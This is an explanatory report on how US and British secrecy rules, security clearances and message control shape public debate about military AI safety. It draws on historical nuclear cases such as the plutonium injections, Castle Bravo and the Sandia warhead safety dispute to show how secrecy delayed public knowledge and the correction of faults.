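# How secrecy and security clearances shape public debate about the safety of military AI

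## What are secrecy and clearance rules, and where do they touch military AI?

Military AI is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for work that once needed human judgement. Some programs support targeting by sifting drone video, radar returns and phone records and proposing things to strike. Intelligence analysts use similar tools to translate intercepts and to find patterns in collections of reports too large to read. Autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon defines them, can select and engage targets, once activated, without further action by an operator. Military staff also use general language models, the technology behind commercial chatbots, for drafting, coding and planning. They sometimes do this on a classified network, a government network cut off from the public internet and open only to cleared users.

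In June 2026, President Trump directed US national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the directive calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and for agencies to protect the most advanced models, and the data centers that power them, from foreign adversaries. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it also updates governance and oversight policies. Public debate about the safety of these systems takes place under secrecy rules that are mostly decades older than the systems themselves.

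People in this debate use "safety concern" to mean at least four things. The first is malfunction, when a system does something its operators did not intend, such as an image program mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. The second is harm to civilians, which can happen without a malfunction if commanders set a loose threshold for strikes or give the human checker a few seconds per target. The third is misuse, when a working system is used for something that law or policy forbids, such as spying on the government's own citizens. The fourth is strategic danger between states. For example, software that speeds up warning and response may leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Outsiders can assess some of these concerns better than others. Neighbours and journalists can document a wrecked apartment block without clearance, and a scholar can argue about crisis stability from published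 doctrine, but error rates are in test data that the programme holds.

### How information becomes secret

Classification means marking information so that only approved people may see it, because its release could harm national security. In the United States, the rules come mostly from the president. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the system. Under the order, an authorised official may classify information that the government owns or controls if it falls within one of eight subjects and the official can identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. The information is Confidential if a leak could cause "damage",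 Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and to choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which level applies.

The eight subjects include weapons systems, intelligence methods and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". The last is probably the most important for AI safety. If testers find that a certain paint pattern makes a target-recognition program fail, that is both a safety finding and a vulnerability an enemy could exploit. The Obama administration's order also forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Both provisions can bear on the same test report, and which one applies depends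 on the official's reason for classifying it, which outsiders rarely see.

Few people decide for the first time that information should be classified. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661 delegations of the authority to do so. Everyone else with a clearance classifies "derivatively", by copying the marking from an earlier document or looking the topic up in a classification guide. Whoever writes the guide for an AI programme therefore decides most of what will be kept from the public about it. That year the office inspected nine guides from the Commerce and State departments and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. Eight did not fully meet the requirements. Three either lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader.

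Nuclear weapons information has separate, stricter rules. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. This information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, unless the government releases it. *Dubious Secrets* (Richelson, Burr and Blanton, 2003) cites a 1997 Department of Energy study group that thought this automatic secrecy encouraged overclassification.

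AI has no such category. An algorithm that a company invents with its own money stays outside the classification order unless the government owns or controls it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider whether Congress could write an AI counterpart to the 1946 scheme. They want to keep dangerous research away from malicious actors, and they regard the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent. But they see the First Amendment as an obstacle. A court would probably treat the classification of private research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, and would uphold it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

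### Who gets access, and what they owe afterwards

Under the Obama administration's order, a person can access classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The finding of eligibility is called a security clearance.

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own initiative. An agency has to establish a need for access before vetting starts, so an employer or a government office must sponsor the candidate. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drugs and arrests. Investigators check the answers, and adjudicators weigh them against thirteen guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, finances and past handling of protected information. Automated checks continue for as long as the clearance lasts. An agency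 that develops doubts about someone can suspend their access immediately. If it revokes the clearance, it normally gives written reasons, and the person can reply and appeal within the executive branch, but courts seldom review the merits of the decision. Access also ends when a contract runs out or a job no longer requires it.

Need to know means that cleared people see only the secrets their task requires. A Top Secret clearance does not open every Top Secret file, so an engineer who tests a sensor may never learn that the software behind it failed in another unit. Special access programs restrict access further. Only a few senior officials, such as the secretary of defense, can create one, and normally they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary rules will not protect it. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head can limit the Information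 Security Oversight Office's access to its director alone.

The order lets agencies waive the need-to-know requirement for historians and certain former officials. In an emergency, agencies may also disclose classified information to uncleared people to meet an imminent threat to life. The order has no such exception for independent safety reviewers, who can get access only if an agency decides it needs them.

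Even after leaving the job, people who have held clearances must submit writing to the government before publishing it. Courts have upheld this duty, called prepublication review. How far it extends depends on what the person signed, and agreements for access to intelligence compartments are especially explicit. Authors who disagree with the reviewers also have fewer internal remedies than serving officials. Current holders of classified information can challenge a marking and appeal to an interagency panel, but the order excludes manuscripts under prepublication review from that procedure. Agencies reported 1,384 full-time-equivalent staff working mainly on declassification in fiscal 2024, of whom only 58 handled prepublication review, compared with 539 who handled requests from the public.

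### Unclassified, and still out of reach

Controlled unclassified information is a category below the classified levels. Officials may withhold it from the public under government handling rules, although its release would not meet the test for classification. President Obama set up the category in 2010 to replace various agency markings. By the end of fiscal 2024, only half of the agencies in the Information Security Oversight Office's survey had finished a policy for it, but the Defense Department reported that it had, so the category is in practical use for military AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Overcoming a Culture of Secrecy* event in November 2025, a questioner said the category cost $4 billion a year and had no value. Ezra Cohen, a former acting under secretary of defense for intelligence, conceded that the rollout had gone badly but defended the purpose. He said foreign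 spies target small machine shops as well as Lockheed Martin, and much of what those suppliers hold is sensitive without being classified.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information protected by another statute, including Restricted Data. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information, which matters when a contractor owns the model. Exemption 5 protects internal advice that precedes a decision, and Exemption 6 protects personal privacy. An agency still needs an applicable exemption to withhold a record marked as controlled unclassified information, because the marking alone is not a ground for refusal.

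Requesters can sue, and judges may inspect the documents in private, but judges have seldom overruled agencies. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* (Quist, 2002) reports that as of 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a lower court's ruling against an agency's claim that documents were classified. Quist found one such ruling after that, in 1995.

Since 2014 Britain has had three classification levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official covers all routine government business, so strictly speaking British civil servants produce nothing unclassified. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current or former members of the intelligence services to disclose anything about their work without authority, whether or not the disclosure does harm. For other officials and contractors, disclosures about defence are criminal if they do damage. The Act has no public-interest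 defence. The United States has no equally general statute and relies on the Espionage Act, some narrower laws and signed agreements. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft called an American official secrets act unnecessary, as Richelson and colleagues note. British law is more generous in one respect on requests for records. The Ministry of Defence must weigh the public interest before it refuses a request on defence grounds, which Exemption 1 does not require of American agencies. Britain's intelligence agencies, however, fall outside its freedom of information act altogether.

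### Three filters

All these rules form three filters between a safety concern and the public. The first, *what may be known*, applies to content and consists of the rules on classification, Restricted Data and controlled unclassified information. The second, *who may speak*, applies to people and includes nondisclosure agreements, prepublication review and message control. Message control means rules on who may speak for an institution, to whom, and with what approval, whether or not the content is classified. The third, *what the institution chooses to say*, is what it publishes out of everything it lawfully could.

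Agencies can withhold information even when it is unclassified. In December 1990 Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent the secretary of defense a four-page memo about reorganising the Defense Intelligence Agency. When the National Security Archive, a private research group, requested it, reviewers blacked out nearly everything, including unclassified paragraphs. Richelson and colleagues explain that the reviewers relied partly on Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers internal advice and which agencies are free not to invoke. The department withheld the unclassified paragraphs because it preferred not to release them. An unclassified memo advising against the purchase of an AI targeting system could be withheld on the same grounds.

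Before Russia attacked Ukraine, by contrast, the president instructed US officials to release intelligence because publication suited US policy. Under the classification order, a leak does not declassify information, so the people who know a fact best may have to keep quiet even after it has been widely reported. In 2003 the Pentagon was still reluctant to name the countries that had hosted its Jupiter missiles around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, although the missiles had left forty years earlier and their location had long been an open secret.

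### How much is classified without need

Officials have complained for at least half a century about overclassification, which means classifying information that needs less protection or none. Their estimates of its extent are high but not very reliable. Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, estimated that only ten percent of classification served the "legitimate protection of secrets". According to the blog Unredacted, Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, said in 2004 that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Both men had unusual access to classified material, but neither based his estimate on a sample. Kean was also reading about an attack that had already happened, so some of the reasons for secrecy had presumably expired. Other officials have denied that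 overclassification occurs at all.

Agencies reported 14.2 million classification decisions in fiscal 2005, but Aftergood (2006) pointed out that the official report offered no way to assess how many were unnecessary. Twenty years later, even the total is no longer available. Michael Thomas, who directs the Information Security Oversight Office, told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that "there's no way to collect" such figures.

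Success rates for people who challenge classification depend heavily on who is objecting. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) described a year in which government employees filed hundreds of challenges to particular markings and won 8% of them. Members of the public who took old documents to the interagency appeals panel in fiscal 2024 did far better. Of 33 documents, the panel released 20 in full and 6 in part. But those requesters had persisted for years, and the papers included files on Laos in 1961 and Iraq in 1991. Neither rate is a good guide to how a challenge involving a current weapons programme would fare. Inspectors also found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they sampled in fiscal 2024, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, a paperwork fault that is not evidence that the contents should have been public.

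Cases where two reviewers handled the same page are better evidence that judgement varies. A 1974 CIA report on terrorism included a joke item about a plot against the Christmas courier flight of the "Government of the North Pole". One reviewer released the item in 1997, but another withheld it in 1999.

Cohen attributes this to habit, saying that new intelligence staff learn informally that everything should be classified, and under time pressure they mark a document Secret and send it on. Jennifer Sims, a former State Department intelligence official on the same panel, stressed that the reasons for secrecy are often real, because lives, operations and the vulnerability of troops are at stake. The two views are compatible. Testimony from officials of both parties makes it very likely that a good deal of material is classified unnecessarily, but it isn't enough to estimate what share, and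 nobody seems to have published a figure for military AI.

Correction through appeal is slow. The appeals panel had about 1,200 cases waiting in fiscal 2024. It decided 14, closed 44 on administrative grounds and received 34 new ones. At that pace, clearing the queue would take about fifty years. In August 2026 the backlog was still above 1,200, and more than half of those cases were there because agencies had missed their own deadlines to answer. That month, the Information Security Oversight Office issued new procedures meant to settle many appeals with a single ruling.

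## Which nuclear dangers did secrecy keep from the public, and why?

The US Atomic Energy Commission is probably the best-documented example of how secrecy affects which safety concerns reach the public. This civilian agency took over the nuclear weapons programme from the Army in January 1947. It built bombs, paid for medical research and promoted civilian reactors until Congress voted to break it up in 1974. Many of its files are now open, so historians can compare the reasons officials gave one another for withholding a document with the reasons they gave the public, which nobody can yet do for military AI.

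### The plutonium injections

During and shortly after the Second World War, doctors working for the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the atomic bomb, injected plutonium into hospital patients. They wanted to learn how the body distributes and excretes the metal, so that the project could protect its workers. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995), together with the report it introduces, is the main authority on what happened next. President Clinton appointed the committee of fourteen private citizens in January 1994 and ordered federal agencies to show it any relevant document, secret or not.

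In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the Manhattan Project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing a scientific paper on two of the patients, arguing that it contained nothing beyond what the declassification guide already allowed. Two months later an officer of the new Commission disagreed. The committee quotes the officer's reasons in *The AEC's Reaction*, a section of its full report. The paper gave the locations of the experiments and the autopsy findings, its cold tone would have "a very poor effect on the public", and without proof of consent everyone involved was open to "a devastating lawsuit". One of the Chicago doctors said in 1974 that the patients had agreed orally, but nobody had put it in writing. The committee concluded that the Commission was guarding against litigation and publicity, not foreign powers.

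On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Army Corps of Engineers told an Atomic Energy Commission information officer to let "no document be released which refers to experiments with humans" if it might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Staff were to mark such papers Secret. The Institute of Medicine's *Improving the Presumptive Disability Decision-Making Process for Veterans* (2008) reprints the instruction. Staff at first also applied it to routine checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures, until another colonel explained that it covered only material deliberately put into the body. The notes to the *ACHRE Report*, the full report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, also record a protest from Harold Hodge, a University of Rochester pharmacologist who wanted a chapter released in 1948. Hodge wrote that none of it was human experimentation unless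 that term included measuring a man's height.

In July 1947 the biology and health directors at Argonne National Laboratory said that releasing the plutonium papers would not damage the national interest. The Atomic Energy Commission still refused to release them, because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

By then the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, had started to set rules for future experiments. His two letters of 1947 required some hope of benefit to the patient and, by November, written informed consent. Officials applied the same rules to past experiments and could declassify only those that met them. All seventeen plutonium injections that preceded the letters broke both rules. Readers of the open literature would therefore have seen a sample that excluded the worst cases. The rules reached few of the Commission's own researchers.

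Wright Langham of Los Alamos and the Rochester doctors wrote a fuller report in 1950. It became the basis for plutonium safety procedures in many places, but outsiders could not get it until 1971, when the researcher Patricia Durbin persuaded the Commission to lower its marking. In late 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* named several of the patients. Deseret News' *1950 memo said N-experiments were Nazi-like* (1993) reported that in December David Egilman, a physician who had investigated the experiments, gave the press a 1950 memorandum in which a Commission scientist warned that a proposed human study would have "a little of the Buchenwald touch". The government released the Haywood memorandum in 1994, 47 years after it was written.

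An official named Thompson denied in 1950 that the government ran such experiments. Jonathan Moreno of the committee's staff told reporters that Thompson was either covering up or misinformed, according to The Harvard Crimson. Need-to-know rules can lead an honest spokesman to issue a false denial because they keep him from learning about the secret work.

The plutonium papers were not typical of the Commission's medical work. The committee identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments that the federal government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small tracer doses that probably hurt no one, and many had appeared in medical journals. In 1955 the Commission's medical advisers reported that less than 5% of the medical programme was classified. A well-read doctor could have known about most of this research, though probably not about the plutonium patients or why their records were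 withheld.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on the surface of Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Castle Bravo, was predicted to release about 6 megatons but released 15. The fireball sucked up some ten million tons of coral, and coarse radioactive fragments quickly fell back onto the people of Rongelap, about 110 miles away, and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*.

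The Commission announced that it had moved American personnel and 236 islanders "according to plans as a precautionary measure", that nobody had burns and that all were well. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* calls the statement false and notes the oddity of describing people as both "unexpectedly" exposed and evacuated on schedule. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) collects documents that contradict other parts of the official account. The islanders were evacuated two days after the test, when heavy fallout had already landed. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, said the fishing boat had been inside the danger area, but it had been 14 miles outside. The Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. The government also blamed a change in the wind, an explanation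 that a Defense Department study rejected in 2013.

Officials kept withholding information through the summer. American specialists, citing security, would not tell the Japanese doctors treating the crew what the ash contained. In May the Commission's medical staff concluded that some of the men might not recover. Officials asked the congressional committee that received this report to keep it quiet because publicity would have "unfavorable repercussions". In July the State Department learned that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. One crew member died in September of liver disease that the radiation may have made worse.

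Some of the Commission's errors were honest mistakes. In *Castle Bravo revisited*, Wellerstein (2013) describes Strauss as aiming to reassure rather than to tell the truth, but also finds "honest ignorance" about fallout. The first US hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, had contaminated an area similar to Bravo's, but the wind carried the debris over open sea, where nobody measured it. Many planners concluded that such bombs produced little fallout and saw no need to evacuate the islands before Bravo.

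The public did not learn the size of the danger zone until almost a year after the Bravo test, and an outsider published an estimate before the Commission did. Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, used unclassified information to estimate that one such bomb could spread fallout over about 10,000 square miles downwind, and that 28 could make an area that was home to 50 million Americans uninhabitable without protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955) reports that Strauss released the Commission's own figures about a week later, on 15 February 1955. By these figures, Bravo's fallout would have threatened the lives of nearly everyone who took no protective measures in a belt 140 miles long and up to 20 miles wide. Across some 7,000 square miles, survival might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. The two estimates measure slightly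 different things, but Lapp had the scale right. He may not have forced the release, since a draft of the Commission's statement seems to have been circulating by 2 February.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, went further and worked out how the bomb was built. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion. Fusion itself produces little long-lived radioactivity, so a bomb with only these two stages should have produced fallout similar to that of an ordinary atomic bomb. Measurements of the ash from the *Lucky Dragon* implied far more. Rotblat correctly inferred a third stage, in which neutrons from the fusion reaction split a casing of ordinary uranium. Wellerstein attributes 10 of Bravo's 15 megatons to fission, about 500 times the yield of a 20-kiloton atomic bomb.

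Rotblat's success supports the Commission's best argument for secrecy. Anyone who knew how much radioactivity had come down, and over what area, could estimate how much of the energy came from fission and hence guess at the third stage, so fallout figures that bore on safety were also clues to the bomb's design. In a report in the Wilson Center's archive, the Soviet scientist N. M. Emanuel drew the same conclusion as Rotblat from Bravo's fallout. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, found that debris could reveal an even more valuable secret, because its isotope ratios show that the fission explosion strongly compresses the fusion fuel, which was the key to making the weapon work. British scientists learned this from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Hirsch and Mathews that the Soviets could have learned it from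 the American test of 1952. Two senior advisers had wanted to postpone that test partly for this reason, and this counted against one of them, Robert Oppenheimer, at his security hearing in 1954.

Bethe was describing what a competent laboratory could have done. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he collected fresh snow to look for American debris, but a chemist poured the concentrate down the drain. Even if the risk was as serious as Bethe thought, secrecy about the ash did little to reduce it. The Soviets could gather debris from the air, and Japanese scientists, who were not bound by an atomic secrecy law, analysed the ash and published its composition. In May 1955 John Cockcroft, one of the heads of Britain's atomic programme, wrote in *Nature* that a hydrogen bomb makes 100 to 1,000 times the radioactive products of an atomic bomb. *Radiological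 Hazards* (Cockcroft, 1955) gave readers much the same clue that Rotblat had used.

The argument also does not cover everything the Commission withheld or misstated. An enemy could not have learned anything about the bomb from a truthful statement about burns, the date of the evacuation or the position of a fishing boat.

### The reactor accident studies

The Commission's civilian reactors raised safety questions that did not involve bomb design. In the mid-1950s private insurers would not cover the full risk of a reactor accident, and Congress wanted to know how large that risk was. The Commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory for an estimate and published it in March 1957 as WASH-740. Brookhaven's analysts considered a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts about thirty miles from a large city. In their worst case, half of the radioactive material in the core escaped, killing 3,400 people,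 injuring 43,000 and causing $7 billion in property damage. The experts they consulted thought such an accident extremely unlikely, with guesses ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

The Commission used these numbers to help show why the industry needed government backing, and that September Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited liability for a single accident to $560 million.

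In 1964, with the act coming up for renewal, the Commission asked Brookhaven to revise the study for the much larger reactors that utilities were starting to order. In the new worst case, an accident would cause as many as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in property damage. One working paper compared the affected area to that of Pennsylvania. The Commission never published the revision. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the congressional committee that the damage would be no less than in the 1957 study and might be substantially more. That was accurate, but he gave no figures. The working papers came out in 1973, when critics of nuclear power threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

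Commission staff reasonably objected to publishing because the calculation assumed that every safety system failed, and nobody knew how to estimate a credible probability of that. Newspapers would have printed the 45,000 and left out the assumptions. The figure was also probably too high, since later American studies found that much less radioactive material would escape than Brookhaven had assumed. But outside reviewers could have found that error sooner if they had seen the work. Officials had also published a worst case without a reliable probability in 1957, when the figure was smaller and helped the industry. The simplest explanation for the change is that they feared the new number would reduce support for reactors. They did not need to classify the study, because no freedom of information law existed in 1965 and they could leave it unfinished.

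### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman, a chemist and physician, set up a biomedical division at the Atomic Energy Commission's Livermore laboratory in 1963 to study the effects of radiation. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from weapons tests had caused the deaths of about 400,000 American infants and fetuses. Gofman's colleague Arthur Tamplin checked the claim and estimated no more than about 4,000 deaths. Commission officials welcomed the rebuttal but not the new estimate. They wanted Tamplin to criticise Sternglass in an article for general readers and publish the lower estimate separately in a specialist journal, but he refused.

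That October, Gofman and Tamplin told a meeting of engineers that federal limits on radiation were too loose. They estimated that if the whole US population received the permitted average dose of 0.17 rad a year, about 16,000 more people would get cancer or leukaemia annually. They soon raised the figure to 32,000. The Commission's staff replied, correctly, that reactors exposed the public to a tiny fraction of that dose and that nobody planned to go near the limit. Gofman and Tamplin answered that in that case the Commission had no reason to keep the limit so high.

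Gofman and Tamplin's employer let them keep speaking, but their work at Livermore shrank. Tamplin lost most of his staff of about a dozen, and Gofman lost funding for his research on cancer and chromosomes and left the laboratory in 1973. Both called this retaliation, while managers attributed it to budgets and priorities. The managers' explanation is hard to rule out without a comparison with other Livermore groups, though the timing favours retaliation.

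In 1972, a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the permitted dose would cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and called the limit unnecessarily high. So Gofman and Tamplin had probably overstated the risk severalfold, but they were right that the limit was too high. Their estimates were not classified, so their case belongs to what the previous section called message control. It suggests that an agency can discourage a safety finding without classifying it.

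### Embarrassment, liability and security

*Restricted Data* (2021), Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes a system that people with different aims fought over from the start. Scientists wanted to publish, soldiers wanted to deny knowledge to enemies, and politicians feared spies. Officials also released information to manage discussion. In August 1945 the Army published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the bomb, partly so that scientists would know what they could and could not discuss. On this account, the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions had no single motive.

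When Haywood wrote the 1947 memorandum, staff could classify information because it was embarrassing, even if releasing it was unlikely to harm national security. The Manhattan Project's security manual followed Army rules that allowed this, as the Institute of Medicine's reprint shows. In 1945 a committee of scientists had recommended that the government immediately release all medical and health studies, except where they contained some other military secret. The Commission publicly endorsed this principle but departed from it in private. In February 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission (1948) told Congress that its report omitted some subjects "for reasons of national security". At the time, its insurance and public relations staff were reviewing medical papers before release, and they continued until at least April 1949. In one review the insurance branch worried that a paper "might arouse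 some claim consciousness" among former employees. Albert Holland, the Commission's acting medical adviser, had proposed in September 1947 that documents about "known medical or public health hazards" be classified Confidential.

Some officials may not have seen a difference between bad publicity and a threat to security. The committee allows for this possibility in its notes on the human experiments, and it is even more plausible for Bravo. After the test, the Indian prime minister called for a halt to nuclear testing, and the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium because they thought the United States would lose its lead over the Soviet Union. Someone who agreed with them could sincerely regard a frightening story about fallout as a military danger. But this reasoning would justify hiding any hazard serious enough to turn voters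 against a programme.

The Commission's defenders can also point to how much it released. It advertised its supply of radioactive isotopes to researchers, and a government handbook on the effects of atomic weapons was on public sale from 1950. The Advisory Committee accepted that some secrecy was merited in many cases. But the *ACHRE Report*, in the conclusion to its secrecy chapter, describes programmes whose secrecy the committee could explain more easily by public relations than by security. In the early 1950s, researchers measuring fallout in human tissue collected the bones of stillborn infants under a cover story. When the committee asked surviving participants in 1995, they could not reconstruct a national security reason for the secrecy. The government also released radiation into the environment on purpose, usually to test equipment or to see how the radiation dispersed. Congressional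 investigators knew of thirteen such releases in late 1993, and two years later the count had risen to several hundred.

Richelson and colleagues borrow the phrase "secrets of convenience" from the writer Thomas Powers for details that officials withhold because releasing them would invite criticism. The plutonium papers fit that description almost perfectly, since officials wrote down their reasons for withholding them. The withheld reactor study fits too, though the motive is inferred. For Bravo, the record indicates both a real design secret in the fallout data and plain misstatements about the victims. These cases can't show how common each motive was across the Commission's work, because investigators were looking for wrongdoing, some collections of records had vanished, and nobody has randomly sampled the decisions.

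Since 1951, presidential orders have allowed classification only for national security reasons. Yet in the early 1970s, officials reportedly still cited adverse publicity as a reason to keep details of the plutonium injections secret.

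## Did secrecy slow the repair of known faults?

The Atomic Energy Commission used secrecy mostly to hide dangers from outsiders, but secrecy rules can also hinder people inside a programme who are trying to repair it. Error correction means noticing a fault, reporting it, accepting the report and fixing the fault, and secrecy rules can interfere at every step. Engineers may not see the accident reports that would reveal a pattern. If a superior ignores their warning, they may have nobody else to tell. Officials who don't want to accept a warning face no pressure from voters or reporters, who don't know about it. A repair may reach users late or without an explanation. But open organisations ignore warnings too. Engineers on NASA's space shuttle, a largely public programme, saw seals on the booster rockets erode for years before the Challenger exploded in 1986. A long delay in a secret programme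 is therefore weak evidence that secrecy caused the delay.

### Sandia and the older warheads

Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the electrical systems that arm and fire them. Bomber crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 scattered plutonium. Over the next few years, Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon components to learn how they behaved in accidents, and found that their behavior was often unpredictable. A charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity. Solder meant to melt and break a circuit could flow back and reconnect it.

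As a remedy, the engineers designed a barrier that keeps stray electricity from the detonators and opens only to a signal unlike anything an accident would produce. In a fire, a vital component fails before the barrier does. Sandia and Los Alamos also recommended insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a fire or on impact.

Robert Peurifoy read through the accident reports only after he became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He later said he had been unaware of many accidents because he had no access to the information. Need-to-know rules had thus delayed the first step in correcting faults, which was for an engineer who designed bombs to learn about the accidents.

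The next obstacle was opposition from management, which had little to do with secrecy. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), an internal history by the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, describes how senior managers responded to Peurifoy's February 1974 proposal to refit the older bombs. Two vice presidents successfully opposed it, arguing that a refit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

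That November, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, sent the warning in a letter to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's military division. The letter, reprinted in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, concerned weapons carried by aircraft. Fowler recommended retiring or refitting seven types and replacing four others over ten years. Until then, he wanted them on alert aircraft only for missions that national security absolutely required. Stevens describes the response as "mostly delaying actions", mainly demands for detailed studies of each weapon.

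Sandia's staff then showed their burnt circuit boards to anyone who would look. By mid-1985 they had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people. About 800 of those people came from outside the laboratory, including generals and several secretaries of the armed services. By 1990 the audience had reached about 5,000. The Air Force still kept some of the older weapons on alert, so the delay can't have been mainly because cleared officials didn't know about the problem.

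A lack of money explains some of the delay. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents, cites an official estimate of $360 million for refitting the two most widely used Air Force bombs. A refit of one of them, the Mark 28, began in 1984 and stopped a year later for lack of funds. The armed services also considered deployed weapons theirs to manage. They thought the risk was low, and had some grounds for thinking so, because serious accidents had become rare after the Air Force stopped flying bombers on airborne alert in 1968.

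Secrecy sometimes made things worse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran their own study of the stockpile from 1975 to 1977 and did not give Sandia the results, although a Sandia engineer had worked on it full time. According to Schlosser, the services stopped telling Peurifoy about accidents at around the same time. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. In a closed hearing in 1988, Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, told senators that with a different wind the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

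Habit also limited who heard about the problem. Gordon Moe worked on weapons matters at the White House in the early 1970s and had the necessary clearances, but he recalled that nobody raised it with him. Peurifoy's group preferred to stay within official channels.

### How the SRAM-A came off alert

The dispute peaked over the W69, the warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that B-52s carried. In 1988 Moe led a review for the Energy Department, which had taken over the Commission's weapons work. Moe's panel used the W69 as its main example and concluded that attention to safety had waned. Stevens calls that year's correspondence between senior Energy and Defense officials evasive. In 1989, junior officers on the staffs of both departments resisted mentioning the missile in the annual safety report to the president. Controlling the message can evidently keep a fault from the president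 as well as from the public.

The breakthrough came partly through luck. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, visited Sandia and heard Peurifoy's briefing. He asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Watkins did not, so Glenn told him. Moe then briefed Watkins, and the matter reached Dick Cheney, the defense secretary. Their departments ordered another study.

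In February 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories raised safety concerns at a House hearing. Between 23 and 29 May R. Jeffrey Smith published six articles about those concerns in the *Washington Post*. In early June Cheney ordered the SRAM-A off alert bombers until a study of its safety was finished. In July the study confirmed that the weapon was not safe enough, and in December Cheney made the order permanent.

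The National Security Archive (2022), which obtained a redacted copy of the Stevens history, credits Congress and leaks to the press with forcing the agencies to confront the problem. The timing of Cheney's first order supports that. But Congress was already acting on what it had heard from the laboratories almost three weeks before the first article, since Kidder's 1991 report to Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, dates the House committee's letter about an outside panel to 3 May. The Cold War was also ending, which made the missile easier to give up. The articles probably hastened the order, but it's hard to say by how much.

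In 1990 the laboratories had a motive for speaking up that they had lacked in 1974. According to von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, warhead safety had become their leading argument against a treaty banning all nuclear tests. In July President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy that the revelations underscored the importance of testing. But the faults were real, and Kidder, a Livermore physicist who thought a test ban important, largely agreed with the House panel about what was wrong with the existing stockpile.

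### What the Drell panel found

The panel consisted of three physicists: Sidney Drell of Stanford; John Foster, a former director of Livermore; and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley. They published an unclassified version of their report in December 1990. They were concerned that serious problems had gone unattended for so many years after becoming known. Drell told Congress that people in the laboratories had been calling attention to the problems but had no effective way to bring them to the top.

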